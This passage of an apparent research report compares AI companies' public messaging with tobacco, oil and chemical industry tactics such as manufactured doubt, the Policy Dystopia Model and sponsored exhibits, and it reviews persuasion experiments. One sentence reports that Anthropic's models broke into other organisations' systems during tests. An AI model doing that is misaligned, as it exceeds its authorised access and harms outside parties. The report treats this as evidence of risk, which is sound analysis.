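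Mowshowitz, who supports many of Amodei's proposals, objects that leading the Race to the Top also means racing towards superintelligence. Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company can influence its competitors without being in first place, though less strongly. A company that took the danger seriously could therefore give up some of its lead without abandoning its strategy.

Sincerity and self-interest can also coexist. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025), the technology editor who later gave a commercial explanation for pacing wrote that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking". Both judgements could be correct, because people find it easier to believe what suits them, and a company founded on a theory about AI safety will tend to hire people who accept it.

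A company's choices are the best evidence of whether it believes its own warnings when acting on those warnings would weaken its competitive position. For example, a leading company could support a limit that applied only to the most capable models, even though its competitors could catch up while it waited. A company that mainly wanted to protect its lead would oppose that limit.

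## How did tobacco and fossil-fuel companies shape beliefs about harm?

Tobacco and oil companies publicly cast doubt on dangers that their own staff took seriously. Historians know this because lawsuits, leaks and journalists have made many of the companies' private records public. Outsiders have less evidence of what AI companies believe, and mostly have to judge from their public actions. Critics often expect AI companies to behave as tobacco and oil companies did, but the comparison is much closer on some points than on others.

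### The Frank Statement and after

By the early 1950s there was strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which uses tobacco as a warning for AI, cites a 1954 American Cancer Society study that found smokers had a 52% higher death rate. On 4 January that year, the cigarette makers published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers that reached an estimated 43 million Americans. According to *Jan. 4, 1954*, an archive page that reproduces the text, 14 companies and trade associations sponsored it. They questioned the research, assured readers that cigarettes were safe and promised to pay for impartial studies.

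To keep that promise, the companies founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. According to the text published by PBS, a scientist "of unimpeachable integrity" would run its research, with advice from scientists who had no interest in the cigarette business. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* reports that John W. Hill, the head of a public-relations company, had convinced the chief executives that it was better to support science than to shun it. The companies could then prolong the controversy by funding researchers who doubted the link between smoking and disease.

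Manufactured doubt usually works by persuading people that the question of a product's safety is still open. The company doesn't need to prove that the product is safe, because unsure smokers have a reason to carry on and unsure legislators have a reason to wait. Bommasani and colleagues quote a tobacco executive who wrote "Doubt is our product", and add that the companies' private research confirmed the dangers.

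Sugar producers used the method before tobacco companies did. They set up a research foundation in 1943, and the tobacco committee hired the foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, in 1954, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*.

In 1966, American regulators first required a health warning on cigarette packets, a single line stating that smoking "may be hazardous". Tobacco companies had lobbied for this mild wording and opposed a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on every packet. They also offered voluntary limits on marketing. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document showing that companies knew such agreements were ineffective. The companies promoted them anyway to head off binding rules and improve their standing with governments.

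Outsiders could prove little of this until the 1990s. A few thousand internal documents leaked in 1994, and a 1998 settlement between the companies and 46 states made millions more public (Smith and McDaniel 2016, *The Policy Dystopia Model*, a commentary on a study of the same name). The settlement also closed three industry research bodies, including the successor to the 1954 committee. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* reports that in 2006 a court barred American tobacco companies from rebuilding them.

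The largest public archive of such records, which also covers other industries, now holds about 150 million pages. Akselrad and Proctor (2026), in *INDRA*, warn that researchers can't always take the records at face value, because some employees wrote memos with a future court case in mind. The records are also better evidence of what companies intended than of how many smokers they persuaded.

### The Policy Dystopia Model

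Spreading doubt about science was only part of the tobacco companies' political work. In *The Policy Dystopia Model*, Ulucanlar, Fooks and Gilmore (2016) examined how the companies fought taxes and limits on marketing. They started from two earlier reviews that had selected the best research, and used 45 papers on taxation and 20 on marketing. They labelled every argument and action they found, without fixing the categories in advance. They grouped the labels from the taxation papers first, then revised the groups as they worked through the marketing papers.

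The resulting model has two parts. The first consists of arguments that a proposed rule will lead to a dystopia, in which the rule fails and the economy and society suffer. The second consists of the actions companies take to spread these arguments and make them believable.

In a 1989 document, Philip Morris planned to use several voices to argue its case, including those of independent scientists and, finally, "the smoker". If a government proposed a higher cigarette tax, for instance, an economist might predict lost jobs and falling tax revenue. A former police officer might warn that smugglers would profit, and a campaigner against poverty might point out that the tax takes a larger share of a poor smoker's income. A health analyst might add that it wouldn't reduce smoking anyway. All of them would sound concerned about the public without mentioning tobacco profits.

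The arguments exaggerate the rule's costs and deny its benefits. Ulucanlar and colleagues also found that the arguments entirely omit the wider economic and social benefits of better health.

They sorted the companies' actions into five groups:

- **Managing coalitions:** Companies recruited allies such as restaurants, trade unions and women's groups, often with money. They also created at least 15 organisations that looked like independent citizens' groups.
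- **Managing information:** They paid for favourable studies, publicised them widely and attacked unfavourable ones. The Tobacco Institute, a trade body, dropped a proposed study of how children saw smoking because it doubted that the results would help.
- **Direct influence on policy:** They used lobbyists, donations, threats to withdraw investment and seats on government committees.
- **Litigation:** They sued, or threatened to, even when their lawyers expected to lose, because the possible cost could discourage governments.
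- **Illicit trade:** Some took part in smuggling, which they then cited as evidence against taxes.

R.J. Reynolds created both a group to campaign against smuggling and a company that maintained its own smuggling networks in Canada. The industry then used the smuggling problem to get a tax increase reversed.

Companies preferred to defeat a proposed rule. When they couldn't, they tried to delay or weaken it, overturn it later, or find a way around it. They also tried to prevent future rules, for example by supporting weak state laws that stopped cities from passing stronger ones.

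Only six of the papers record claims that the evidence was too weak, while about 20 record complaints that the government was unreasonable or unaccountable. Manufactured doubt may therefore have mattered less in these disputes than its reputation suggests. However, the sample covers taxes and marketing, where nobody needed to deny that smoking kills. Most of the papers are about rich countries, and some describe events from the 1970s.

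A more important limit for anyone applying the model elsewhere is that Ulucanlar and colleagues recorded which arguments companies used but did not test whether each one was true. They rely on other research to judge that the industry exaggerated. A cigarette tax can increase smuggling a little even if the companies greatly overstate the effect.

### What ExxonMobil said in different places

The oil companies' case is closer to AI than tobacco's is, because the danger they faced was still mostly in the future. In 2015 journalists published internal documents in which Exxon's scientists had discussed global warming since the late 1970s. ExxonMobil accused the journalists of picking quotations unfairly and invited the public to read the documents. Supran and Oreskes (2017) did so in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, comparing the documents with the company's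 scientific papers and its "advertorials", paid advertisements in *The New York Times* that looked like opinion articles.

Two researchers classified 187 documents by whether they acknowledged that global warming was real and caused by humans, expressed doubt, did both or took no position. One researcher coded every document, and both independently coded a random sample of 36, agreeing on the overall position of 89% of the sample.

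| Type of document | Total | Took a position | Acknowledged human-caused warming, as a share of those that took a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed publications | 72 | 47 | 83% |
| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 80% |
| Other publications, such as speeches and conference papers | 47 | 35 | 66% |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 12% |

Of the advertorials that took a position, 81% expressed only doubt. In 1997, as governments prepared to negotiate the Kyoto climate treaty, one called the science "too uncertain to mandate a plan of action". Another, from 2000, used a graph of sea temperatures in part of the Atlantic. Lloyd Keigwin, the scientist whose data it used, called this "very misleading" because the graph could not represent the whole planet.

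Because scientists had good reasons for doubt in the early years, Supran and Oreskes treated doubt about whether the world was warming as reasonable in documents dated up to 1990, and doubt about whether humans were the cause as reasonable up to 1995. Those were the years in which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, first reached each conclusion.

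This allowance greatly changes the results for the internal documents, nearly all of which date from before 1990. Without it, only 17% acknowledged human-caused warming without expressing doubt, 61% mixed acknowledgement with doubt and 22% expressed only doubt. An Exxon briefing from 1982, for example, estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.3–3.1°C, but found no clear evidence that warming had begun. Exxon's staff had a serious forecast but were not certain of it. The company's conduct looks much worse in the late 1990s, when its advertorials stressed doubt that its own scientists mostly did not express in their publications.

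ExxonMobil objected that the study blurred the difference between Exxon and Mobil, which merged in 1999. The difference matters because Mobil ran the early advertorials, and a company can't hide knowledge that only another company has. A 2020 addendum by Supran and Oreskes answers most of this objection. They searched 1,448 advertisements and found 39 from 1989–2004 that took a position, 72% of which expressed doubt. They also showed that Mobil had done its own mainstream climate research before the merger, and that the merged company continued to advertise doubt.

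The advertising later became vaguer. From 2005, 15 advertorials acknowledged human-caused warming, but 14 did so only indirectly, mostly by discussing ways to cut emissions. Thirteen used the word "risk". A company can thus admit a danger in general terms without clearly stating its cause.

### How accurate were ExxonMobil's forecasts?

Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, digitized 16 temperature projections reported by the company's scientists in 12 documents from 1977 to 2003, and compared them with the warming that followed, up to 2019. ExxonMobil's scientists had produced 12 of the projections with models they built or ran, usually with outside colleagues, and had taken the other four from other researchers.

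A projection can be wrong because its authors misjudged the climate or because they misjudged how much fuel people would burn. The team therefore used two tests. The first compared warming per decade. The second divided the temperature change (ΔT) by the change in the extra heat that human activity traps (ΔF, in watts per square metre) and scaled the result to a doubling of carbon dioxide:

*implied warming per doubling = 3.7 × ΔT ÷ ΔF*

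For example, if the temperature rose by 1°C while trapped heat rose by 1.85 watts per square metre, the implied warming would be 2°C. A model could pass this test even if its emissions forecast was wrong.

On the first test, 10 of the 16 projections (63%) were consistent with what happened. Some documents gave high and low scenarios, and if each graph or table counts only once, 10 of 12 (83%) passed. On the second test, 75% passed by either count. A projection with a wide margin of error passes such tests more easily, so the team also calculated a "skill score", on which 100% is a perfect forecast and zero is no better than assuming no change. ExxonMobil's projections of warming over time scored 67% on average. The predictions that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

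In 2000 ExxonMobil's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that there was not "a sufficient scientific understanding of climate change" to make reasonable predictions. He could have known that the company's projections agreed with those of independent scientists at the time, though not how accurate they would look in 2019. Two of the study's three authors have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, which is a reason to check their judgements, though other researchers can examine the same documents.

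### Is there a common set of tactics?

Other industries have used many of the same methods. Goldberg and Vandenberg (2021), in *The science of spin*, compared five cases: the tobacco, coal and sugar industries; Syngenta, which makes the weedkiller atrazine; and the Marshall Institute, a think tank, with scientists who played down climate change. They identified 28 tactics for manufacturing doubt. Five appeared in every case:

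- attacking the design of unfavourable studies over minor flaws
- recruiting respected people as supporters
- misrepresenting data, for example by picking out favourable results
- using exaggerated or absolute language, such as "junk science"
- influencing government agencies and laws.

Goldberg and Vandenberg conclude that these five tactics are the most effective and the strongest sign of manufactured doubt. Their evidence supports neither claim well. They chose organisations that were already notorious and did not measure whether any tactic worked. They also had no comparison group of honest companies, many of which also recruit respected supporters and lobby governments. An investigator should give more weight to rarer behaviour, such as suppressing incriminating results, which appeared in four of the five cases.

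In *Strategies to expand corporate autonomy*, Hoe, Weiger and colleagues (2022) drew on 59 research reviews and found that tobacco, alcohol and sugary-drink companies shared six broad strategies, including challenging unfavourable science and creating a positive image. They also found that international health organisations have given alcohol and soft-drink companies, but not tobacco companies, a large part in their work. AI companies, which governments regularly consult, may be more like the alcohol and soft-drink industries than like tobacco.

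### Where the comparison with AI holds

Smoking was already killing people when the Frank Statement appeared, but the worst harms from advanced AI are still forecasts. Bommasani and colleagues cite an international panel that grouped AI risks by the evidence for them in early 2025. Evidence of harm was clear for scams, bias and privacy violations, and growing but uncertain for AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control.

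Some of that second group has since become easier to observe. Anthropic has told investors that its models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, so a company that denied that such things happen would be disputing a known fact. Experts still disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Jensen Huang's "0% chance" was overconfident, but it was manufactured doubt only if he privately believed otherwise. AI today looks more like oil in about 1980 than like tobacco in 1954, and Exxon's worst conduct came later, as the evidence became stronger.

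AI companies also differ from tobacco and fossil-fuel companies in that they have published many of their own warnings. ExxonMobil's advertisements contradicted its scientists, whereas Dario Amodei and Sam Altman have warned the public about losing control of AI. Their companies' advertising is more like ExxonMobil's in what it omits. Supran and Oreskes found that 24 of ExxonMobil's documents discussed the danger that climate policy would make its oil reserves worthless, but none of its advertorials did. Similarly, Anthropic's commercials omit the catastrophic risks described in its prospectus.

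An AI company could also warn the public that AI is dangerous in general while withholding a bad test result for one of its own models. This secrecy could do more damage than ExxonMobil's did, because university and government scientists knew as much about the climate as ExxonMobil's staff. Leading AI developers have the most complete information about their models, and outsiders often can't repeat their tests.

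The third difference is that the AI industry is divided. Fourteen tobacco companies and trade associations signed a single advertisement in 1954, while Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz finance opposing political networks. Rivals have a reason to expose each other's misleading claims, which makes it harder for one account to dominate. But companies that disagree about regulation may still share an interest in building more data centres or keeping certain test results private.

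No comparable archive exists for AI. Leaks have revealed a draft bill and some internal disagreements, but nobody outside the companies can systematically compare private memos with public statements, as Supran and Oreskes did. The lack of an archive does not clear the companies, since critics of tobacco in 1970 had none either. If one ever opens, the memos in it may be less candid, because AI executives know what happened to the cigarette makers and can write with that in mind.

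### How California used the cases

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, requested the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in September 2024, the month he vetoed a bill on catastrophic AI risk. The report's main lesson from tobacco is that governments should require companies to disclose what they know about risks. It concludes from the oil industry's example that independent experts should check companies' claims, an approach it calls "trust but verify". Bommasani and colleagues say in the report that they don't mean to suggest AI companies have the same motives as tobacco and oil companies. They note that many AI companies have called for transparency and published safety frameworks, but that it's too early to know whether the companies will live up to them.

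The report oversimplifies the history of the oil industry. It calls the energy companies' internal evidence "conclusive", although Exxon's early documents were full of caveats. It also refers to forecasts with "63%-83% accuracy", but those figures are the share of projections that passed a test. More importantly, it suggests that independent risk assessment could have changed the outcome, but independent scientists were already publishing similar forecasts and political action was still slow. The recommendation for independent assessment is better supported in AI, where outside experts lack access to much of the evidence.

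Tobacco and oil are also cases where the feared harm turned out to be real. The report adds examples of successful rules, such as seat belt laws and building codes, but no examples of expert warnings that proved false. A legislator who learned only from these cases would expect companies to be wrong whenever they reassure the public.

### Which arguments against AI rules fit the model?

Several arguments against regulating AI resemble those in the Policy Dystopia Model. The table compares them.

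| Argument in the model | Counterpart in AI | Match |
|---|---|---|
| The rule will cost jobs | Build American AI's warning that driving away data-centre investment will lead to job losses | Close |
| The government is hostile to free enterprise | The claim that regulation is red tape and stifles innovation | Close |
| The wrong people will benefit | The claims that China will win the race, or that large laboratories will shut out start-ups | Close |
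| The rule is not needed | Huang's view that governments should use existing laws | Close |
| The evidence is too weak | Huang's description of existential fears as a "distraction" | Partial, because experts disagree about this danger |
| The rule will make the public less safe | Amodei's argument that if his side stopped, authoritarian states might build powerful AI first | Partial, because he opposes a halt but supports other rules |
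| The rule will increase smuggling | No argument of similar importance | None |

Build American AI paid influencers whose posts did not make clear who sponsored them, much as tobacco companies spoke through other people. It also wants federal rules to replace state ones, which resembles how tobacco companies used state laws to block stronger city rules. However, a national standard could be stricter than the state laws it replaced.

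The tobacco model fits Anthropic and OpenAI less well when they ask for new regulation. Like the tobacco companies, they warn of a terrible future, but they name AI as the cause, whereas the tobacco companies blamed proposed rules.

If an argument resembles those made by tobacco and fossil-fuel companies, that is a reason to check it, but not to reject it. David Sacks, for example, says that AI rules would burden small companies. Legislators could test this objection by offering to exempt those companies. If the rules' opponents then dropped their objections, the burden on small companies was probably their real concern. If they predicted a different disaster instead, they would be behaving much more like the tobacco companies.

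## How have other industries promoted a future through stories and exhibitions?

Tobacco companies predicted disaster mainly through lobbyists, allies and advertisements. Other businesses have shown the public whole imagined futures in exhibitions, television programmes and fiction. They either present a future built around their product, in such detail that it seems natural and inevitable, or depict a frightening world without the product.

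Stories and exhibitions can both mislead people without containing a false statement. A story promotes by omission when it shows something true or plausible but leaves out drawbacks or alternatives that people need to know about.

### General Motors' Futurama

At the New York World's Fair, which opened in April 1939, General Motors showed visitors America as it might look in 1960. The company hired Norman Bel Geddes, a theatre designer, to create the exhibit. Rejeski describes the ride in *Who Needs Futurists When You Have The World's Fair*. Visitors sat in high-backed chairs on a conveyor belt, which carried them above a model with 500,000 buildings, over a million trees and 50,000 cars, 10,000 of them moving. Recorded messages explained each scene as the chair reached it. After 15 minutes the ride ended at a full-size street crossing, as though the visitors had landed in 1960. They left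 with a badge that read "I Have Seen the Future".

The ride made one future seem natural partly by giving visitors no choices. Everyone followed the same route and heard the same explanation. Visitors saw everything from above, so they couldn't see a traffic jam from the driver's seat or talk to a resident.

The exhibit promoted a national system of motorways, which taxpayers would have to fund. Two years earlier, a Harvard traffic researcher had calculated that Americans would buy 5–10 million more cars if they had an efficient street system. The roads would cost an estimated $3 billion, and the New York planner Robert Moses doubted that governments could borrow enough to build them. In E. L. Doctorow's novel *World's Fair*, a father says after the ride, "We must build them the highways so they can sell us the cars." *How The Original Futurama Transmuted America* quotes this as the best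 comment on the exhibit, but Doctorow published the novel in 1985, so it is poor evidence of what visitors thought in 1939.

Futurama addressed real problems. Cars in New York City averaged 15 miles per hour, and road accidents cost the country about $1 billion a year. But the exhibit did not present alternatives, such as spending the same money on railways and trams. It also left out the people whose homes stood in the way. General Motors wanted cities "replanned around a highly developed modern traffic system", according to NYC Urbanism's *Futurama, City of 1960*, and Utah State University Libraries' *Envisioning an Interstate* describes the model city as free of slums. When governments later built motorways through cities, they demolished many poor neighbourhoods.

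About five million people saw Futurama, and it was the most popular exhibit at the fair, according to opinion polls that May. The country had about 131 million people, so under 4% of the population saw it, and fewer if some visitors went twice. Rejeski gives the share as almost 5%, which is too high.

Historians cannot show that the exhibit brought about the motorways. Rejeski observes that by 1960 much of America looked like the model, but the exhibit may only have depicted what was going to happen anyway. Americans already loved cars. The federal roads bureau's proposal for a national network reached Congress days before the fair opened, and Congress did not fund the interstate system on a large scale until 1956.

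According to *General Motors' America* (2017), a post about his work on the blog Architecture Here and There, the architectural historian Nathaniel Walker thinks earlier historians concentrated on government planners. Walker describes a two-decade General Motors campaign. In 1929 the company's research director, Charles Kettering, said his job was "to make people dissatisfied with what they already have". That is good evidence of the company's intentions, but not of any effect on policy.

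### Disney's *Our Friend the Atom*

On 23 January 1957, the American network ABC broadcast *Our Friend the Atom*, an episode of Walt Disney's weekly television show. The film scholar Mark Langer explains in *Disney's Atomic Fleet* (Animation World Network) that Disney made the episode in cooperation with the US Navy and General Dynamics, which built the first nuclear submarine.

The government had wanted such a film for some time. President Eisenhower launched the "Atoms for Peace" campaign in 1953 to publicise peaceful uses of nuclear energy. In December 1955 the acting head of the US Information Agency, which handled publicity abroad, wrote to him about promising talks with Disney on a cartoon. Langer argues that the campaign was meant to counter opposition to nuclear weapons. Nautilus' *The Disneyfication of Atomic Power* says the government launched it as propaganda, with no real peaceful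 programme in place.

General Dynamics could show the public very little of its work because its main projects were secret, according to Cooper Hewitt, a design museum. The company exhibited pictures about peaceful uses of atomic energy instead.

The film compares nuclear energy to a genie in a fairy tale. A fisherman opens a bottle and releases a genie who has sworn to kill whoever frees him. The fisherman tricks him back inside and lets him out only when the genie promises to grant wishes. The narrator compares an atomic explosion to the angry genie and nuclear power to the helpful one. To make the science less alarming, he describes a reactor as a big furnace and demonstrates a chain reaction with mousetraps and ping-pong balls. He promises that clean reactors will replace coal and oil, that radiation will improve crops and livestock, and that people will travel in atomic cars, trains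 and planes.

Walt Disney also played down the film's authority. "We don't pretend to be scientists. We're storytellers," he says on screen, as quoted by the University of Texas blog viz. A scientist, Heinz Haber, then takes over the narration, so the programme gives viewers both a fairy tale and an expert's endorsement of it.

Several of the promises about atomic energy came true. Nuclear reactors now supply nearly a fifth of America's electricity without the soot that coal produces, and doctors use radioactive materials to find and treat cancer. Atomic cars never arrived. General Dynamics was commissioned to build the first atomic aeroplane, but the government cancelled the programme in 1961.

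The film acknowledged that atomic energy could kill, but Langer's detailed account of it doesn't mention radioactive waste, reactor accidents or the cost of the electricity. People could have raised these issues at the time. That September, Congress passed a law limiting how much the nuclear industry would have to pay after an accident, because private insurers would not cover the full risk. Even a viewer who took only accurate information from the film might not have learned that the public would bear part of that risk.

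No reliable audience figure survives for the broadcast. ABC repeated it in April, and the same publicity campaign included a 165-page companion book with pictures by 22 Disney artists, according to the Eisenhower Foundation. *Time* magazine reported in 1954 that almost a billion people had seen at least one Disney film, which explains why the government wanted Disney's help.

There is even less evidence of its effect. Langer calls the film and the book enormous successes, but he cites no survey of viewers. His main evidence of successful persuasion is one newspaper reporter's delight at a submarine ride that opened at Disneyland in 1959, also with General Dynamics' cooperation. Nuclear power expanded in the following decades, but electricity companies had to consider fuel prices and government subsidies as well as public opinion.

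### Monsanto's *The Desolate Year*

*Silent Spring*, by the biologist Rachel Carson (1962), begins with an imaginary American town where pesticides have killed the birds and made people ill. The rest of the book presents evidence about DDT and similar chemicals. In October 1962, the month after the book came out, the chemical company Monsanto responded with *The Desolate Year*, a short dystopia about an America without pesticides. Insects emerge "genus by genus, species by species", and hunger and disease follow (quoted in Lappe, 2015, *A Desolate World without GMO Crops*).

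The essay's main claims were partly true. Pesticides had helped farmers grow more food, and DDT had protected soldiers and civilians from malaria and typhus. But Monsanto answered a proposal Carson had not made. She wrote, "It is not my contention that chemical insecticides must never be used," and soon grew tired of repeating it to interviewers, according to Mart (2010), in *Rhetoric and Response*.

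Carson wanted much more careful use of pesticides, along with other ways to control pests. Distillations' *Loud and Clear* notes that one of these was to release sterilised insects so that the pests would fail to breed. Monsanto's story left out this middle course, so famine seemed to be the only alternative to current practice. In *How to make a villain*, Hecht finds the same approach among Carson's other early critics. Carson's book left its most radical implications unstated, so these critics had to make her seem more extreme than she was.

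Carson's critics accused her of omissions too. *Professional Entomology and the 44 Noisy Years since Silent Spring* (Krupke, Prasad and Anelli, 2007) describes a complaint by a reviewer, Davis, that she ignored the successes of chemical pest control. He had checked 23 of her most striking examples and found the facts essentially correct but very selective. Her book differed in giving readers evidence they could check and proposing a policy that her opponents could have answered directly.

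Krupke and colleagues report that Monsanto distributed 5,000 copies of *The Desolate Year*, far fewer than the bestseller *Silent Spring* had readers, though newspapers that received the essay could pass its message on. A trade association also campaigned against *Silent Spring*, but sources disagree about the budget. Krupke and colleagues, relying on a biography of Carson, report that the association spent more than $250,000, while Environment & Society Portal's *Industrial and Agricultural Interests Fight Back* puts the budget at $25,000.

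The industry also tried to stop others from supporting Carson. The trade association warned newspaper and magazine editors that favourable reviews could cost them advertising, and a pesticide maker, Velsicol, threatened *The New Yorker* with a lawsuit. These threats came closer to narrative capture than Monsanto's essay did, because they were meant to keep a contrary account from the public. *The New Yorker* published its extracts anyway, and the book became famous.

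Two pieces of evidence suggest that the frightening story persuaded few people, though neither isolates the effect of Monsanto's essay. In April 1963 the chemist Robert White-Stevens, who spoke for the industry, appeared with Carson in a CBS television programme that 10–15 million people watched. He warned that following her would mean a return to "the Dark Ages". Mart, a historian, thinks this backfired because he seemed abrasive while Carson was calm, but nobody measured viewers' opinions before and after the programme.

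The other evidence comes from surveys by the Entomological Society of America in 1962 and 1963, which found no statistical change in public opinion about the need for insect control or the use of insecticides. The society had an interest in this result because many of its members worked with insecticides. Its surveys could also have missed growing support for stricter rules, since a person can want fewer insects and still want insecticides regulated more tightly.

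The United States banned most uses of DDT in 1972, but farmers' overall use of pesticides had doubled by 1994. Mart attributes the growth partly to the industry's ability to absorb criticism. The industry had portrayed Carson as an extremist, but Mart also thinks that Carson and her supporters unintentionally limited the book's impact by stressing the misuse of pesticides, which implied that ordinary use was fine.

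Monsanto later used the same method to defend genetically modified crops. Lappe, who campaigns against such crops, quotes the company's chief technology officer, Robert Fraley, asking a radio audience to imagine living without them. Fraley said farmers would use more pesticides and would have to drain wetlands and cut down forests. His prediction may have been partly right, but like the 1962 essay, it compared having the company's product with not having it at all.

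### How similar is sponsored AI fiction?

The three cases differ from one another, and from recent AI film contests, in who controlled the story, who could respond to it, and how much the audience knew about the sponsor.

| Case | Disclosure | Editorial control | Competing voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futurama | Open, in General Motors' own exhibit | General Motors commissioned a single design | Other exhibitors, though rival car makers also stood to gain from better roads |
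| *Our Friend the Atom* | Disney's role was obvious, but the letter to Eisenhower was private | Disney made the film, and its partners' power over the script is unclear | Opponents of nuclear weapons, who had made short films such as *One World or None* (1946) |
| *The Desolate Year* | Open, under Monsanto's name | Monsanto controlled the text | Carson's book, which reached far more people |
| AI film contests | Organisers name their backers but not what each has paid | Entrants write their own stories to the sponsors' brief | Independent films, some of them hostile to AI companies |

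Futurama and the Future Vision XPRIZE both present a future built on technology as something to look forward to. But General Motors was promoting a specific and expensive public project, while Google's films do not call for any law or spending. OpenAI's paper on industrial policy is closer to Futurama because it takes superintelligence for granted, much as General Motors took widespread driving for granted and asked the public for roads.

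As a story, *Our Friend the Atom* has more in common with AI fiction. Like *The Gifted*, the contest's winner, it turns a frightening power into a friend. But the older film gives more weight to the problem of control. The fisherman has to outwit the genie and get him back into the bottle before he can safely ask for anything, whereas the AI in *The Gifted* appears to be kind from the start. Disney also had the government and the armed forces as partners, which gave the film a political purpose that no one has shown in Google's programme.

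The nearest AI counterpart to *The Desolate Year* is more an argument than a work of fiction. Companies and their allies warn that if America slows down, China will win the race or sick people will die waiting for cures. Like the predictions in the Policy Dystopia Model, these warnings may be partly true, but readers can test them by comparing the rule in the story with the rule actually proposed. *The Desolate Year* described a famine caused by a total ban on pesticides, which Carson had not proposed. Similarly, describing a country without AI doesn't answer a proposal for safety tests before release.

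Unlike any of the older cases, a film contest also produces thousands of hopeful films by people who have never met. Viewers could easily take the films' agreement as a sign of what people independently expect or want, even though the brief required every film to be hopeful. Visitors to Futurama, by contrast, knew they were seeing one company's idea of 1960.

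## Do sponsored narratives change what people believe?

Nobody knows whether Futurama or *Our Friend the Atom* changed many minds, because nobody compared the beliefs of similar people who had and had not seen them. Experimenters avoid this problem by randomly choosing who sees a message. Their results suggest that industry messages can change beliefs, usually slightly and for an unknown length of time. The experiments on AI have mostly used texts that researchers wrote, so they are only indirect evidence of how company-sponsored messages affect beliefs.

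### How a message could persuade

A story can persuade people by absorbing them, which psychologists call transportation. For example, someone caught up in a boy's attempt to bring back his mother may not question whether the AI in the story, which spreads through a town's computers, is safe. A fantasy setting may make a story less persuasive. *Meaning Through Fiction*, by Appel, Krause and colleagues, describes earlier research in which people used information from stories, some of it false, to answer factual questions. They relied on it less when the story took place in a fantasy world.

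Repetition may also make sponsored narratives more persuasive. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) explain the "loudness hypothesis", which holds that when two frames compete, the one people encounter more often tends to influence them more because it comes to mind more easily. This favours a sponsor with a large budget, but even a large advertising campaign competes with what people hear from journalists, films and friends.

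Sponsors hire influencers partly because people trust a familiar person more than a company. Evidence on whether the messenger matters is mixed. In one online experiment about AI's effect on the environment, it made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message. A chief executive might be less persuasive than either, since most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies.

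Persuasion can also backfire. People who sense that someone is trying to manipulate them often resist, and some move further from the sponsor's view. A hidden sponsor avoids this reaction until people find out who paid.

### Industry messages with the names removed

*Manufacturing doubt* (Maani, van Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2022) reports five randomised trials that tested the effect of drawing attention to other possible causes of a harm, a tactic that tobacco companies made famous. The trials covered smoking and lung cancer, alcohol and breast cancer, alcohol and harm to unborn children, sugary drinks and obesity, and fossil fuels and climate change.

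Across the five trials, 3,284 people each read one short text from an industry-sponsored organisation, and 3,297 each read one from an independent organisation. SPECTRUM (2022), the research group that led the work, reports that participants did not know where the texts came from. One tobacco text, from 1992, described cancer as a very complex disease and listed diet, viruses, heredity and stress among its causes. Its independent counterpart, from Britain's National Health Service, attributed more than 70% of lung cancer cases to smoking.

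Participants then chose one of three answers: certain that the product increased the risk, uncertain, or certain that it did not. Maani and colleagues combined the last two answers, which they called uncertainty and false certainty, and compared how often each group gave either one.

| Participants, by how much they said they knew | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.60 | 1.28–1.99 |
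| Nothing or a little | 2.24 | 1.61–3.12 |
| A moderate amount | 1.85 | 1.38–2.48 |
| A lot | 1.28 | 1.03–1.60 |

An odds ratio of 1.60 means that the odds of being uncertain or wrong were 60% higher for people who read an industry text than for people who read an independent one. It does not mean that the industry texts confused 60% of their readers. Odds are the number of people who give an answer divided by the number who don't. If 15% of people who read an independent text were uncertain or wrong, their odds would be 15 ÷ 85, or about 0.18. Multiplying by 1.60 gives odds of about 0.28 for people who read an industry text, so about 22% of them would be uncertain or wrong, a difference of seven percentage points.

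The trials had no group that read nothing. The industry texts may have created doubt, the independent texts may have removed it, or both. The result shows that people's views depend on which text they read, but it doesn't show how much an industry text changes the views of someone who would otherwise have read nothing on the subject.

The comparison also depends on the texts. *Behold the merchants of doubt!* (2022), a hostile post on the blog Velvet Glove Iron Fist, also puts the difference at about 7% of participants, and it objects that many of the industry statements were accurate. A text from Drinkaware, a British charity funded by the alcohol industry, listed alcohol as a risk factor for breast cancer, along with age, height and family history. The matching independent text said only that alcohol was a "Group 1 Carcinogen" like tobacco. That is true, but the classification reflects the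 strength of the evidence, not the size of the risk.

The blog is right that "misinformation" is a poor name for some of these texts. This objection weakens the main finding less, because an accurate list of other causes can still leave readers less sure of a real one. A sponsor could create the same doubt about AI by answering questions about the dangers of its models with facts about hackers, careless users and hostile governments.

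People who said they knew little were the most affected, and most people know little about AI safety, so similar messages might work well on that subject. But Maani and colleagues could count doubt as a mistake because the science was settled. The chance of an AI catastrophe is not settled, so researchers could measure whether a message made people less worried, but not whether it made them less accurate.

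### Answering the industry in advance

Campaigners can try to prepare the public for an industry's arguments. In *Competing with big business*, Scully, Brennan and colleagues (2017) tested this in late 2015 by playing mock radio segments to 6,000 Australian adults. Each person heard about one proposal: a tax on sugary drinks, a tax on alcohol, or an end to either industry's sponsorship of sport.

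The control group heard only an introduction of about 18 seconds on the health problem. The other four groups also heard a campaigner argue for the proposal. For some, the campaigner added an "inoculation", which warned that the industry would try to change listeners' minds and answered its likely arguments. Some also heard a mother describe how marketing and low prices undermined her efforts to protect her teenage daughter, and one group heard both the inoculation and the mother. About two weeks later, 3,285 people returned and listened to an industry spokesperson argue against the proposal.

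The table shows how much each group's support differed from the control group's, on a scale from 1 to 7. Bold figures were statistically significant.

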